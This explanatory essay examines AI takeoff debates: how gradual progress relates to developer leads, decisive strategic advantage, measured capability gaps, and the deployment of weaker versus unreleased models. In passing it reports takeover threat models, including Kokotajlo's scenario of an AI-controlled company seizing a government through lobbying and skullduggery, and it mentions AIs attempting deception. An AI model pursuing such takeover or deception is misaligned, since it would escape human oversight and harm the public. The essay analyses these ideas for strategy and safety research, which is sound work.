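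Garfinkel accepted one of the further claims. He thought highly continuous progress would give people more chances to notice problems, because developers would train and use many intermediate systems over several years. He offered this as a reasoned intuition and didn't make it part of the definition of "continuous".

In February 2020 one forum writer sorted the meanings of "takeoff" by what they measure. Some people use the word for locality, meaning whether one project far outpaces the rest or many share the progress. Others use it for calendar time, as Bostrom had, and others for a break in the growth trend of world output. On this scheme, "many developers" is a claim about locality, and it doesn't follow from a view on calendar time or the growth trend.

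Another writer went further in June 2020, separating continuity from steepness and from calendar time, and then asking what each would mean for the things people wanted to know. The answers were roughly these:

| Kind of progress | Will people see AGI coming? | Will they have time to react? | Could one party become unstoppable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sudden jump at AGI | The jump is itself an alarm, perhaps too late | Not if the danger follows quickly | Presumably yes |
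| Continuous, over a short time | Perhaps, because the world visibly changes so fast | Perhaps not, unless slightly weaker AIs help | Maybe, since a few months of secrecy could be enough |
| Continuous, slow and over a long time | Perhaps not, because people get used to each change | Probably, once they notice | Probably not |

Slow, continuous progress, in the bottom row, gives people the most time to react but the least reason to think they need to. Early warning requires people both to notice a failure and to have time to act on it, and in this scheme the conditions that help with one can hurt the other. The short continuous takeoff in the middle row is closest to what Christiano had described, and its answers are mostly "perhaps" and "maybe".

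Sammy Martin, also writing in February 2020, was responding to another retelling, by the philosopher Will MacAskill on the 80,000 Hours podcast. MacAskill had said that prominent people no longer relied on Bostrom's arguments, and that Christiano expected many somewhat misaligned AIs to gain power gradually, rather than a sudden explosion in one AI. Martin thought this exaggerated the change, because both sides still believed that human-level AI would improve extremely fast.

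Martin also pointed out that people can infer much less from continuity than from a discontinuity. If they were confident of a discontinuity, they would more or less know that a superintelligence would appear out of nowhere and form a singleton. Continuous progress, however, can be fast or slow, and a single winner remains possible if something, such as a very large research programme, opens a gap between the leader and the rest. Martin quoted Kokotajlo's scenario as an example.

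In the same post, Martin wrote that calendar time matters more than continuity. A commenter disagreed, saying that continuity determines which kinds of alignment research can work, while calendar time has little influence on the choice between them. For example, a method in which weaker AIs supervise slightly stronger ones could work in a very fast takeoff as long as the steps in capability are small. Calendar time would matter much more to a government trying to pass a law in time.

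These distinctions didn't always reach a wider audience. An introduction to the 2021 conversation between Christiano and Yudkowsky described the gradual view as a continuous rise in investment and capability, with no huge jumps, in which AI has already had a major effect on society by the time AGI arrives. That is a fair account of Christiano's view, but it includes wide use of weaker AI without stating the premise that connects it to gradual progress. The Astral Codex Ten recap described many competing parties shaping the outcome, with an exception for a few big actors, such as the American and Chinese governments and perhaps the largest companies. That exception is easy to overlook, but those few might well be the only ones with frontier AI.

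In his 2022 essay *Continuity Assumptions*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit suggested why the answers so often go together. He wrote that intuitions about whether the world is continuous or discontinuous are among the few "top principal components" of all disagreements about AI safety. In statistics, a principal component is a single direction along which many measurements tend to vary together. Kulveit noted that a person could in principle expect AI to improve smoothly but its generality to arrive in a jump. But he found that in practice, people who expect a jump in one important quantity tend to expect jumps in others too, and soon think in terms of a world before the jump and a world after it.

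People could hold such beliefs together even if none of them supported another. Kulveit thought continuity would produce systems "somewhere in between", such as an AI that tries to deceive people and is bad at it, and so probably allow more than one attempt at getting alignment right. He didn't treat continuity as a guarantee, and thought people might align each system almost perfectly and still end up powerless, with no idea what was going on in the world. He doubted that new evidence would make the two sides agree soon, because their intuitions come from a lifetime of scientific and mathematical reasoning, and clever people can usually fit a single surprising result into their existing view.

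## From gradual progress to many developers near the frontier

The first of the three further claims is that many developers will be close to the frontier. People inferred this from gradual progress, reasoning roughly that because nobody will make a leap, nobody can leave the others behind. The inference also requires that rivals can take each small step soon after the leader does. They might find the same idea themselves, copy it, buy it or hire the people who had it, and they also need enough computing power to use it. A smooth curve for the frontier doesn't show whether rivals can keep up, because it records only the best AI in the world at each date.

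### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose AI capability doubles every year and the second developer is always six months behind the first. The leader's AI is then 2^(6/12), or about 1.4, times as capable as the follower's. If capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes the leader's AI 2^6, or 64, times as capable. Progress is free of jumps in both cases. METR's two doubling times for the length of task that AI can complete fall between these cases. A six-month lead gives a factor of 1.8 when the doubling time is seven months and 2.6 when it is 4.3 months.

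The calculation also works in reverse. If the follower stays within a factor of 1.4 of the leader's capability, it is at most about six months behind when capability doubles yearly and about two weeks when it doubles monthly. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the gap between the same two companies is closing, because one measures it in months and the other in capability.

Meeting Christiano's output test for a slow takeoff doesn't imply any particular number of developers either. In the hypothetical case below, world output meets the test even though a single firm produces all the growth.

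| End of year | Rest of the world | The firm | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 100 | 190 | 290 |
| 6 | 100 | 500 | 600 |

The table shows a slow takeoff with one developer. Output doubles over the first four years, and the first one-year doubling doesn't begin until late in year 5. By the end of year 6, the firm produces five sixths of the world's output. Christiano told Kokotajlo in 2019 that a project so much more productive than everybody else could take over the world just by selling its products. Kokotajlo doubted it, because he thought a government would nationalise or tax such a firm, or a rival would copy it, well before that point.

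### Aeroplanes thirty years early

If the world changes fast enough, twelve months could matter as much as thirty years do now. Christiano replies that a 12-month lead in such a world would be about as hard to get as building aeroplanes 30 years early. At 3% growth a year, world output rises about 2.4-fold in thirty years, so output would have to grow by about 140% a year for twelve months to matter as much. In that world, a developer with a one-year lead has done work that others won't match until output has grown 2.4-fold, and the shorter time doesn't make that work any easier.

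The reply assumes that the difficulty of getting a lead depends on how much progress the lead contains. But some of what shrinks a lead, such as staff changing jobs or spies infiltrating a company, may happen about as fast as it does today. Kokotajlo based his 2019 argument on that possibility.

### A lead of a few months to three years

Kokotajlo asked how large a lead would give a decisive strategic advantage if the future resembled the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. He used the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have been at least 400 points above the entire world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the whole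 world of 1910. If thirty years was enough then, three years should be enough at ten times the speed, and 0.3 years at a hundred times.

The thirty-year figure is shaky. One reader objected that Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel, since the industry of 1910 couldn't have supplied them. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have conquered western Europe first, or reorganised its economy within a year or two and conquered the world afterwards. Neither could prove their claim, and Kokotajlo himself called the whole case an argument by analogy.

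He then had to explain how anyone could get so far ahead without out-inventing the rest of the world combined. In his simple model, each project either publishes the ideas it finds or keeps them secret, and it can use all the public ideas plus its own secret ones. If there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has 100 secret ones, and twenty rivals have 50 each, then the rivals together have ten times as many secret ideas as the leader. But each rival can use only 1,050 ideas, while the leader can use 1,100. To stay ahead, the leader only needs more secret ideas than any one rival has.

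Kokotajlo didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up tenfold or a hundredfold along with technology, because they depend on people and institutions that change slowly. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. He also didn't think a shortage of money would force the leader to share. DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time, by his account, and its parent company kept paying. Britain had failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but he thought a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project.

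In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. The first is a year ahead of the second, but spying, sales and leaks cut this lead to six months. Kokotajlo equated that with 15 to 150 years of the industrial era. But if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, six months equals 5 to 50 years. By his own thirty-year standard, the lead would be enough only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

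Christiano's main objection was economic. If AI is making the economy boom, a project that sells nothing falls behind the ones that sell and reinvest. If everyone else's resources double each year while the secretive project's backers get no richer, after three years the project has an eighth of its original share of the world's spending power. As one reader pointed out, a company can avoid this problem by selling the use of its AI without revealing how the AI works, which the leading American developers now do. A government can also avoid it by taxing the growing economy.

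### Ninety ideas at two speeds

A few months later, Kokotajlo found that he had confused a lead measured in undisclosed ideas with a lead measured in time. He described the mistake in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). As far as he could tell, none of his critics had noticed it.

His example was a project with 100 undisclosed ideas and a rival with 10, so the project is 90 ideas ahead. If the rival gains 30 ideas a year, it needs three years to reach where the leader is now. If everybody speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 300 a year and needs only 0.3 years. The leader still has the same 90-idea lead, but its lead in time has shrunk by nine tenths. To stay three years ahead, it would need to be 900 ideas ahead.

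If the speed-up shortens the leader's lead as much as the lead it needs, the argument no longer shows that a small lead is enough. At the old speed, the leader had a three-year lead and needed a thirty-year one. At ten times the speed, it has a lead of 0.3 years and needs three. It has a tenth of the required lead in both cases, so the speed-up alone brings it no closer to taking over. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff, his term for the sped-up Industrial Revolution, would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. Christiano had made a similar point about aeroplanes.

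The result depends on where the leader's ideas come from. Kokotajlo compared two projects that keep all their ideas to themselves with identical cars speeding up on a motorway slip road. The distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays the same number of seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, a strong wind is in effect pushing both cars. Suppose that after the speed-up, public research produces 270 ideas a year, the leader finds another 30 of its own, and the follower finds 20. In one year, the lead grows from 90 ideas to 100. At the follower's pace of 290 ideas a year, that lead is worth about four months, whereas before the speed-up the lead was worth three years.

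A lone winner becomes more likely as the leader's share of progress rises. Kokotajlo thought a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have a large enough share to win alone. Worldwide progress can be smooth whether the leader's share is 3%, 30% or 100%. Some of the other influences he listed favour the leader, which may find it easier to attract talent and investors and can lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

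One commenter asked whether the power to take over would depend on a lead in ideas rather than a lead in time. Kokotajlo said maybe, and called his own model "a bit janky" on this point. If 90 undisclosed ideas give an army the same edge at any speed of progress, then faster progress doesn't weaken the leader, and a leader that adds to its secrets gets stronger. But if the leader also needs a year to build weapons or win over officials, however fast research moves, a lead of 0.3 years may run out before the leader can use it. Kokotajlo suggested checking whether the number of years needed for dominance had fallen in proportion to the rise in ideas per year, but he had no such data.

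Another commenter thought secrets might be easier to accumulate if research sped up and spying didn't. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads. He ultimately predicted that a decisive strategic advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid change.

Kokotajlo had also learned that he and Christiano disagreed less than he had thought. Christiano accepted that it "wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He doubted only that a company could do it. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company, probably one already controlled by its own AIs, taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery"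 without fighting it. Citing Christiano for the view that gradual progress prevents a single winner is therefore incomplete without his exception for large states.

### Jumps that others soon copied

A sudden jump doesn't guarantee that there will be only one developer, just as gradual progress doesn't guarantee many. Two of the ten large jumps in the AI Impacts survey are useful tests of this.

The 7,000-year jump to nuclear weapons gave the United States a monopoly of about 49 months, by Bostrom's count. That is short compared with 7,000 years, but it would be a very long lead in AI. If METR's recent doubling time of 4.3 months held, a developer 49 months ahead would have AI that could complete tasks about 2,700 times as long as its rival's could.

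High-temperature superconductors spread faster. AI Impacts found that the first of the new materials, discovered in 1986, was 26 years ahead of the trend in the highest temperature at which materials superconduct. A second, in 1987, was another 140 years ahead, and a third that year added ten more. IBM researchers in Zurich discovered the first, and a separate group in the United States discovered the second. Despite the size of these two leaps, laboratories in several countries were soon making both materials.

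The new superconductors were easier to copy than the bomb. A physicist who read the recipe could make them with ordinary laboratory equipment, while a bomb needed scarce material and enormous factories, and its makers kept the design secret. Byrnes expects a lone winner even though his brain-like AI would be easy to copy, so on his account the outcome depends on whether the leader can use its advantage before others copy the AI. The size of the jump affects the outcome only indirectly.

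### The measured gaps in 2025 and 2026

Since 2023, the best public evidence on how far apart developers are has come from two kinds of measurement. One is Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two AI models' answers. In May 2023, the top American model, GPT-4, had over 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had under 1,000, according to Fortune's (2026) report on Stanford University's annual AI Index. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* reports that by March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464.

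News stories described this last gap as 2.7%, but that percentage means very little. Arena scores work like chess ratings, so only the differences between them matter. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would change no predictions, but it would shrink the gap to 1.6%. Expected votes are a more informative measure. As the American lead fell from 300 points to 39, the share of votes American models could expect to win fell from about 85% to about 56%.

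According to the United Nations University (UNU), the AI Index also placed six developers within 25 points of one another in March 2026: Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Alibaba and DeepSeek are Chinese, so this figure and the 39-point gap between the countries can't come from the same ranking. Both figures still show that voters rate several developers very close together. Voters may not notice differences that matter for hard work, though, because a person asking for a recipe or a short letter can be equally happy with two models of very different ability.

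The research organisation Epoch AI instead combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table lists one leading model from each of seven developers, using data up to May 2026.

| Developer | Model | Released | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.2 | 155.4–165.8 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
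| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.6 Max | April 2026 | 150.2 | 147.0–159.1 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 149.9 | 147.6–157.1 |

The four American models are within about three points of each other, which is less than the uncertainty in any of their scores. The Chinese models form a second group, roughly seven or eight points behind GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average.

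That delay had ranged from four to fourteen months. AI progress as a whole was continuous over the same years, at least on METR's measure, so nobody could have worked out the length of the delay from the shape of the progress curve.

Another comparison is between closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In October 2025, Epoch AI measured the best open models as three months behind the best models overall. For the period from January 2026, it put the lag at four months, or eight points. The Next Web (2026) reports that the top closed model's lead over the top open one on Arena grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3%. The gap between closed and open models thus widened while the gap between the United States and China narrowed, so whether AI developers are converging depends on which groups one compares.

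A lag in months is hard to measure precisely, because companies release models at irregular intervals. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a lagging model rarely has the same score as an earlier leading one, so the analyst has to compare it with the next model above, the next one below, or a line drawn through them all. For example, Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi K2.6's level five months earlier, with a score of 153.5, and GPT-5 had come close more than eight months earlier, with 150.0. Kimi's lag is therefore five months when compared with the model above and over eight when compared with the one below, and the scores themselves are also uncertain.

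The public record supports a modest version of the claim. About four American companies are near the frontier, and several Chinese ones are some months behind. Whether that counts as "many" depends on the question. That is enough to give customers a choice, but a treaty or a merger could quickly reduce the number, and a few companies could all be subject to one government.

### Who can afford to keep up

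Computing power and money are much more concentrated than test scores. MeriTalk, citing the AI Index, reports that the United States hosts 5,427 data centres, over ten times as many as any other country. However, the number of buildings is only a rough measure of computing power, since a small office's server room has far less than a site that trains AI. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States, 23 times China's $12.4 billion, though these figures exclude government spending.

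American developers may have only a few months' lead, despite having 23 times the money, partly because the leading companies spend much of it on serving customers and on data centres that will train later models. The effect of that spending on the frontier may therefore come with a delay. The cost of competing at the frontier is also rising. Capital spending by the hyperscalers, the handful of companies with the largest cloud data centres, has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Rivals who know every idea the leader has may still be unable to pay for the hardware, so progress at the frontier could stay gradual while developers dropped out one by one.

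### Models that nobody outside can test

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can try, but the frontier also includes models that companies use only internally. Suppose two companies release equally capable models in March. One finished its model that week, while the other finished its model the previous September, used it internally and has since trained a better one. The second company is at least six months ahead, even though the released models show no gap. The delay before release can vary by company and by model, so adding a fixed number of months would not correct for it.

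In late 2026, METR, an outside organization, got a partial view of AI development at Anthropic. It spent 11 weeks there studying how much AI was speeding up the development of new AI, and it examined data on unreleased models. According to a summary by Globaia, METR's estimate of the speedup was higher than the one in Anthropic's published documentation, mainly because METR included those newer models. Anyone judging by the public models alone would therefore have underestimated how fast the company was moving.

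METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The company evidently believes it has ideas that at least some rivals lack and would benefit from. These are the undisclosed ideas in Kokotajlo's model. Outsiders can't tell how many such ideas Anthropic has, or whether OpenAI and Google have just as many of their own.

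### When AI does the research

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the test results are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The lower combined figure would fit with Anthropic having sped up more than its rivals, but it is weak evidence of that because METR studied only Anthropic from the inside.

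Whether this widens Anthropic's lead depends on when the others speed up too. Suppose a leader is three months ahead and doubles its pace, while its rival never does. A year later the leader is 15 months ahead, measured in months of progress at the old pace. Now suppose the rival also doubles its pace when it reaches the level where the leader sped up, which takes three months. By then the leader is six months ahead by the same measure, and the gap stops growing. The rival still needs three months to cover that gap at the new pace, so, as with Kokotajlo's identical cars, the lead has doubled in capability but stayed the same in time.

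The two companies may not be alike, however. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a colleague of the METR evaluators who didn't work on their study, tried to infer how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Capability depends on both the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the methods, so if only the methods improve faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally, so that the pace rises with the square root of labour when the computing power for experiments stays fixed. Labour would then have to increase four- to ninefold. Because easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, she raised this to perhaps tenfold, which is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

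Cotra's formula also implies that automating AI research would make a lead in computing power matter more than it does now. A company with four times its rival's computing power and an equally large human staff can run four times as many experiments, so it finds better methods about twice as fast. If AI does the labour, the company can also run four times as many AI researchers, so it progresses four times as fast. The advantage is probably smaller in practice, since the leader runs out of easy ideas first and its rivals can learn from whatever it publishes or sells.

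METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from growing over the next twelve months, although its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without people, less than a year away. If so, a lead of three or four months could determine which company gets there first. The lead could also be useless if the second company gets there before the first has used its advantage. We can't tell which would happen from the evidence on current gaps, because it doesn't show how quickly a lead in AI research turns into power over others.

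Some people would like one side to have a long lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in a few years. They suggest that a leading power, such as the United States and its allies, could build a strong lead and use it to slow down during the period of fastest change. They think rivals might even agree to this if they believed the leader's promise to share power and wealth afterwards, but that such a promise would be very hard to make believable. A reader of the paper suggested that rivals might sabotage the leader's AI projects before its lead became too large to overcome.

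## From gradual progress to wide use of weaker AI

Similarly advanced developers have to compete for customers, so we would expect weaker AI to be in wide use before advanced AI arrives. The argument from gradual progress is that someone builds a useful precursor, its developer gains by selling it, and buyers adopt it quickly relative to the pace of progress, so much of the world is already using it when the stronger AI appears.

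Continuity bears only on whether a precursor exists. The precursor's usefulness needs separate support, as Yudkowsky's objections showed. Whether a developer sells it depends on business considerations and secrecy, and how fast buyers adopt it depends on regulators, budgets and habits. Davidson, in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, distinguishes how quickly AI's capabilities improve from how quickly its impact on some part of the world grows, and notes that deployment decisions affect its impact much more than they affect its capabilities.

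### Half the money, six months earlier

Christiano's 2018 argument that developers would sell weaker AI rests on investors' incentives. If someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, he argued in a passage quoted in Yudkowsky and Christiano, then it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much six months earlier and train an AI that would merely transform the world, because that investor would enjoy six months of absurd profits. He also argued that a rival could have spent less money earlier to gain a fairly large military advantage, then used it to take the later developer's property.

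The commercial version of the argument that developers will sell the weaker AI assumes that buyers adopt it quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the half-price AI costs $5 billion and would earn $40 billion a year once every likely customer uses it, and that use grows linearly until then. If full adoption takes six months, the AI earns $10 billion before the stronger one appears. If it takes a year, the AI earns $5 billion and just covers its cost. If it takes two years, the AI earns $2.5 billion, and the investor would have done better to wait. These figures ignore running costs and any later sales.

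Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would invest earlier. A board may put $100 million into scaling up a method only after seeing an exciting result, and the slightly weaker AI may not have produced one. He also thought the military version of the argument assumed that everyone could control the most powerful AI they could build.

He granted that weaker AI might make money. Someone might sell a superhuman translator at a high price for six months, but world output wouldn't double and everyone would still die. On this view, the investment argument could be sound even if weaker AI never became more than a profitable niche.

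Christiano expected weaker AI to be used well beyond a niche, though he didn't think this required a large number of users. In 2021 he pointed out that Google was already about 1% of the American economy, imagined it and its peers making up 10–20%, and said that wide adoption "doesn't have to mean that many people." An AI can account for a large share of spending with few users, or be on a billion phones with little effect, so anyone who predicts wide use should say whether they mean economic share or number of users.

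### How long adoption takes

Because new technologies usually spread slowly, critics of slow takeoff argued that powerful AI could arrive while its precursors were still in trials. Christiano answered that current AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be fast, so AI in between will take an intermediate amount of time to deploy.

That may well be true, but adoption also has to keep pace with AI. Suppose buyers need 24 months to adopt a new generation of AI, and a new generation appears every 12 months. The typical buyer is then two generations behind. Later, adoption takes 12 months and a new generation appears every four, so the buyer is three generations behind. Later still, adoption takes six months and a new generation appears every month, so the buyer is six behind. Adoption has sped up gradually, as Christiano said, and is now four times as fast, but the public has fallen further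 behind.

Delays in adoption matter more if takeoff is short. Davidson's median estimate was that training AGI with 2020 methods would take around 10^36 calculations. If his median were 10^31 instead, he would give a 40% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year and a 90% chance of one shorter than ten years. A two-year delay in adoption is a minor problem in a ten-year takeoff, but in a one-year takeoff hardly anybody would adopt the precursors.

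Yudkowsky attributed slow adoption, like slow growth, to regulation and bureaucracy. He said flawless translation could come years before AGI without removing the barriers to trade, migration and hiring abroad, because language was not the only barrier. Christiano replied that somebody would surely be allowed to improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment or power lines. Some countries might refuse, but he thought it improbable that the whole world would. Yudkowsky thought governments were quite capable of all making the same mistake. But he said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in AI income, he would pick a lightly regulated business such as programming assistants or animated companions.

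He also expected research prototypes to be far ahead of products. In his example, the company that ends the world could use the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but the car would still be a few years from sale when the world ended. Christiano answered that self-driving cars would probably be on the roads already, so the question was whether the company could install its improvements in them.

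This reply is stronger than it looks because it applies to much more than cars. The first purchase is often the slow part of adoption, since it requires contracts, training and permissions. Once a business has a coding assistant or a chatbot, the developer can replace the model behind it overnight. Later models can therefore spread much faster than the first, at least where the law doesn't require new approval for every change. But customers get only the models that the developer decides to release.

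### Developers that can afford not to sell

In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies that "go quiet" can do without customers for about five years because they are funded by huge investments or government money. Selling products can also help rivals copy a developer's ideas, a drawback that Christiano's investor ignores.

While the leading companies in his scenario keep their newest ideas to themselves, the rest of the world goes on innovating and people begin to feel the benefits of AI. Weaker AI could therefore be widely used while the strongest AI stays private. A company could even sell each model once it has a better one for its own use, which would bring in money and keep every customer a generation behind.

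### A forecast becomes a release policy

Christiano had predicted wide use because he expected developers to want the profits. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* made wide use a goal. The company planned to release successively more powerful systems and learn from running them in the real world, arguing that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". A gradual transition would give people and institutions time to see what was happening, adapt the economy and write rules. OpenAI wanted to avoid humanity having only one chance to get things right. It also thought more use of AI would generally do good.

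OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its approach to continuous deployment if the harms of releasing models began to outweigh the benefits.

Two outsiders, neither fully convinced, set out the reasoning behind this strategy in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. They argue, among other things, that holding models back can create a sudden jump for the public even when progress at the frontier is smooth. Suppose the best AI doubles in capability every six months. People who get each new model as it appears see twofold steps. If the developer releases nothing for two years and then releases its best model, they see a 16-fold jump. Christiano had similarly said in 2021 that usefulness would rise smoothly except for steps set by arbitrary decisions about when to release.

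Readers of the essay objected that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because the technology mostly determines its speed. They also argued that releasing models speeds up AI research, so society gets more time with fairly strong AI but less time overall.

OpenAI's approach also shows that gradual progress alone doesn't guarantee wide use. A company that has to decide whether releasing each model is wise could decide against it, even while progress stays just as gradual.

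OpenAI's 2025 statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, linked gradual progress more closely to wide use of weaker AI. The company had once pictured AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is discontinuous, it wrote, developers can only practise for that moment by treating today's systems with more caution than their apparent abilities warrant, which is why it had at first withheld GPT-2. If progress is continuous, they make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by thezvi, quotes another version of the text that calls the caution over GPT-2 "disproportionate", where OpenAI's own page uses the milder "outsized".

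In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked what "continuous" was supposed to mean. The question was fair because OpenAI's two worlds leave out a third, in which progress is continuous but too fast for anyone to learn much from each release.

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI said it might restrict access to risky models by testing them in secure settings, limiting them to trusted users, or releasing tools and technologies that an AI had developed instead of the AI itself. In the last case, the public could benefit from the strongest AI without gaining any experience with it.

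OpenAI has since broadened its use of the term "iterative deployment." The company had used it for learning from public releases, but in July 2026 *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* also applied it to limited use of an unreleased model by OpenAI's own staff. The company's November policy, *Managing frontier AI risk*, treats internal deployment as a separate stage, after research and before any outside customer gets access.

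### Who was using AI by late 2026

Weaker AI is in wide use, measured by the number of users. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT alone. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that if the world lasted until 2035, he could perhaps see deep neural networks becoming as common as computers were in 1995 or 2005. Chatbots are probably already as common as computers were in 1995.

Many people can use AI and still use it only in shallow ways. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that inventing a method, building a product on it and spreading that product through the economy are separate processes that move at different speeds. The product can spread only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them,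 which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They agree with Yudkowsky about the delay but about very little else. They foresee decades of manageable change, while he foresees a catastrophe before the products arrive. The growth of world output so far fits both accounts.

Adoption looks very different inside the companies that build AI. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents, AI programs that do long software tasks on their own. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. Before June, the agents ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

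The agents' running time doesn't measure how much they accomplished. Somebody had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and the agents did very little high-level planning. But a change of that size within eight months shows how short the delay can be when the developer is its own customer and doesn't need approval from an outside regulator or purchasing department. If AI progress speeds up, the gap between use inside and outside these companies will probably grow.

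OpenAI didn't say how much of this work ran on unreleased models. The figures therefore show that its staff adopted AI quickly, but not how much better their AI was than what its customers had.

### The models behind the public ones

Better evidence on that came in November from *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be safely released, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, or whether to train new ones at all.

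The sources are unnamed and "far more powerful" is imprecise, but some of what these models can do is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. In both cases, the public got the proofs before it got the model, much as OpenAI had envisaged in its 2025 statement.

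Developers always hold back their newest model for a while because testing takes time. A delay of a few weeks would be compatible with everything OpenAI wrote in 2023, but an indefinite delay would not. Kokotajlo expected companies to keep their best work private to stay ahead. The employees who spoke to Mills were worried mainly about control, but whatever the motive for withholding a model, the public can't use it.

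The profit motive Christiano described hasn't gone away either, since some of these employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, but added that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Governments have also begun to restrict access. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with access approved one customer at a time (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Yudkowsky and Christiano had argued mostly about rules for things AI might produce, such as houses, vaccines and cars, whereas this request was about access to the AI itself. Later that year OpenAI halted the roll-out of a new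 model over safety concerns (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*).

Such limits can apply inside a company too. In August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack abilities and confined the model to more secure research systems. Over the next week, the computing power its researchers used for one major kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Most of that work moved to other models, whose training rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop.

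### What the use of weak models can tell us about strong ones

Useful but weaker systems came first, and their developers sold them. Customers adopted them quickly, although most of the economy has not yet reorganised around AI. So the claim that weaker AI would be widely used holds for AI a few years behind the frontier, but not clearly for the systems just below the strongest ones, which developers may never sell.

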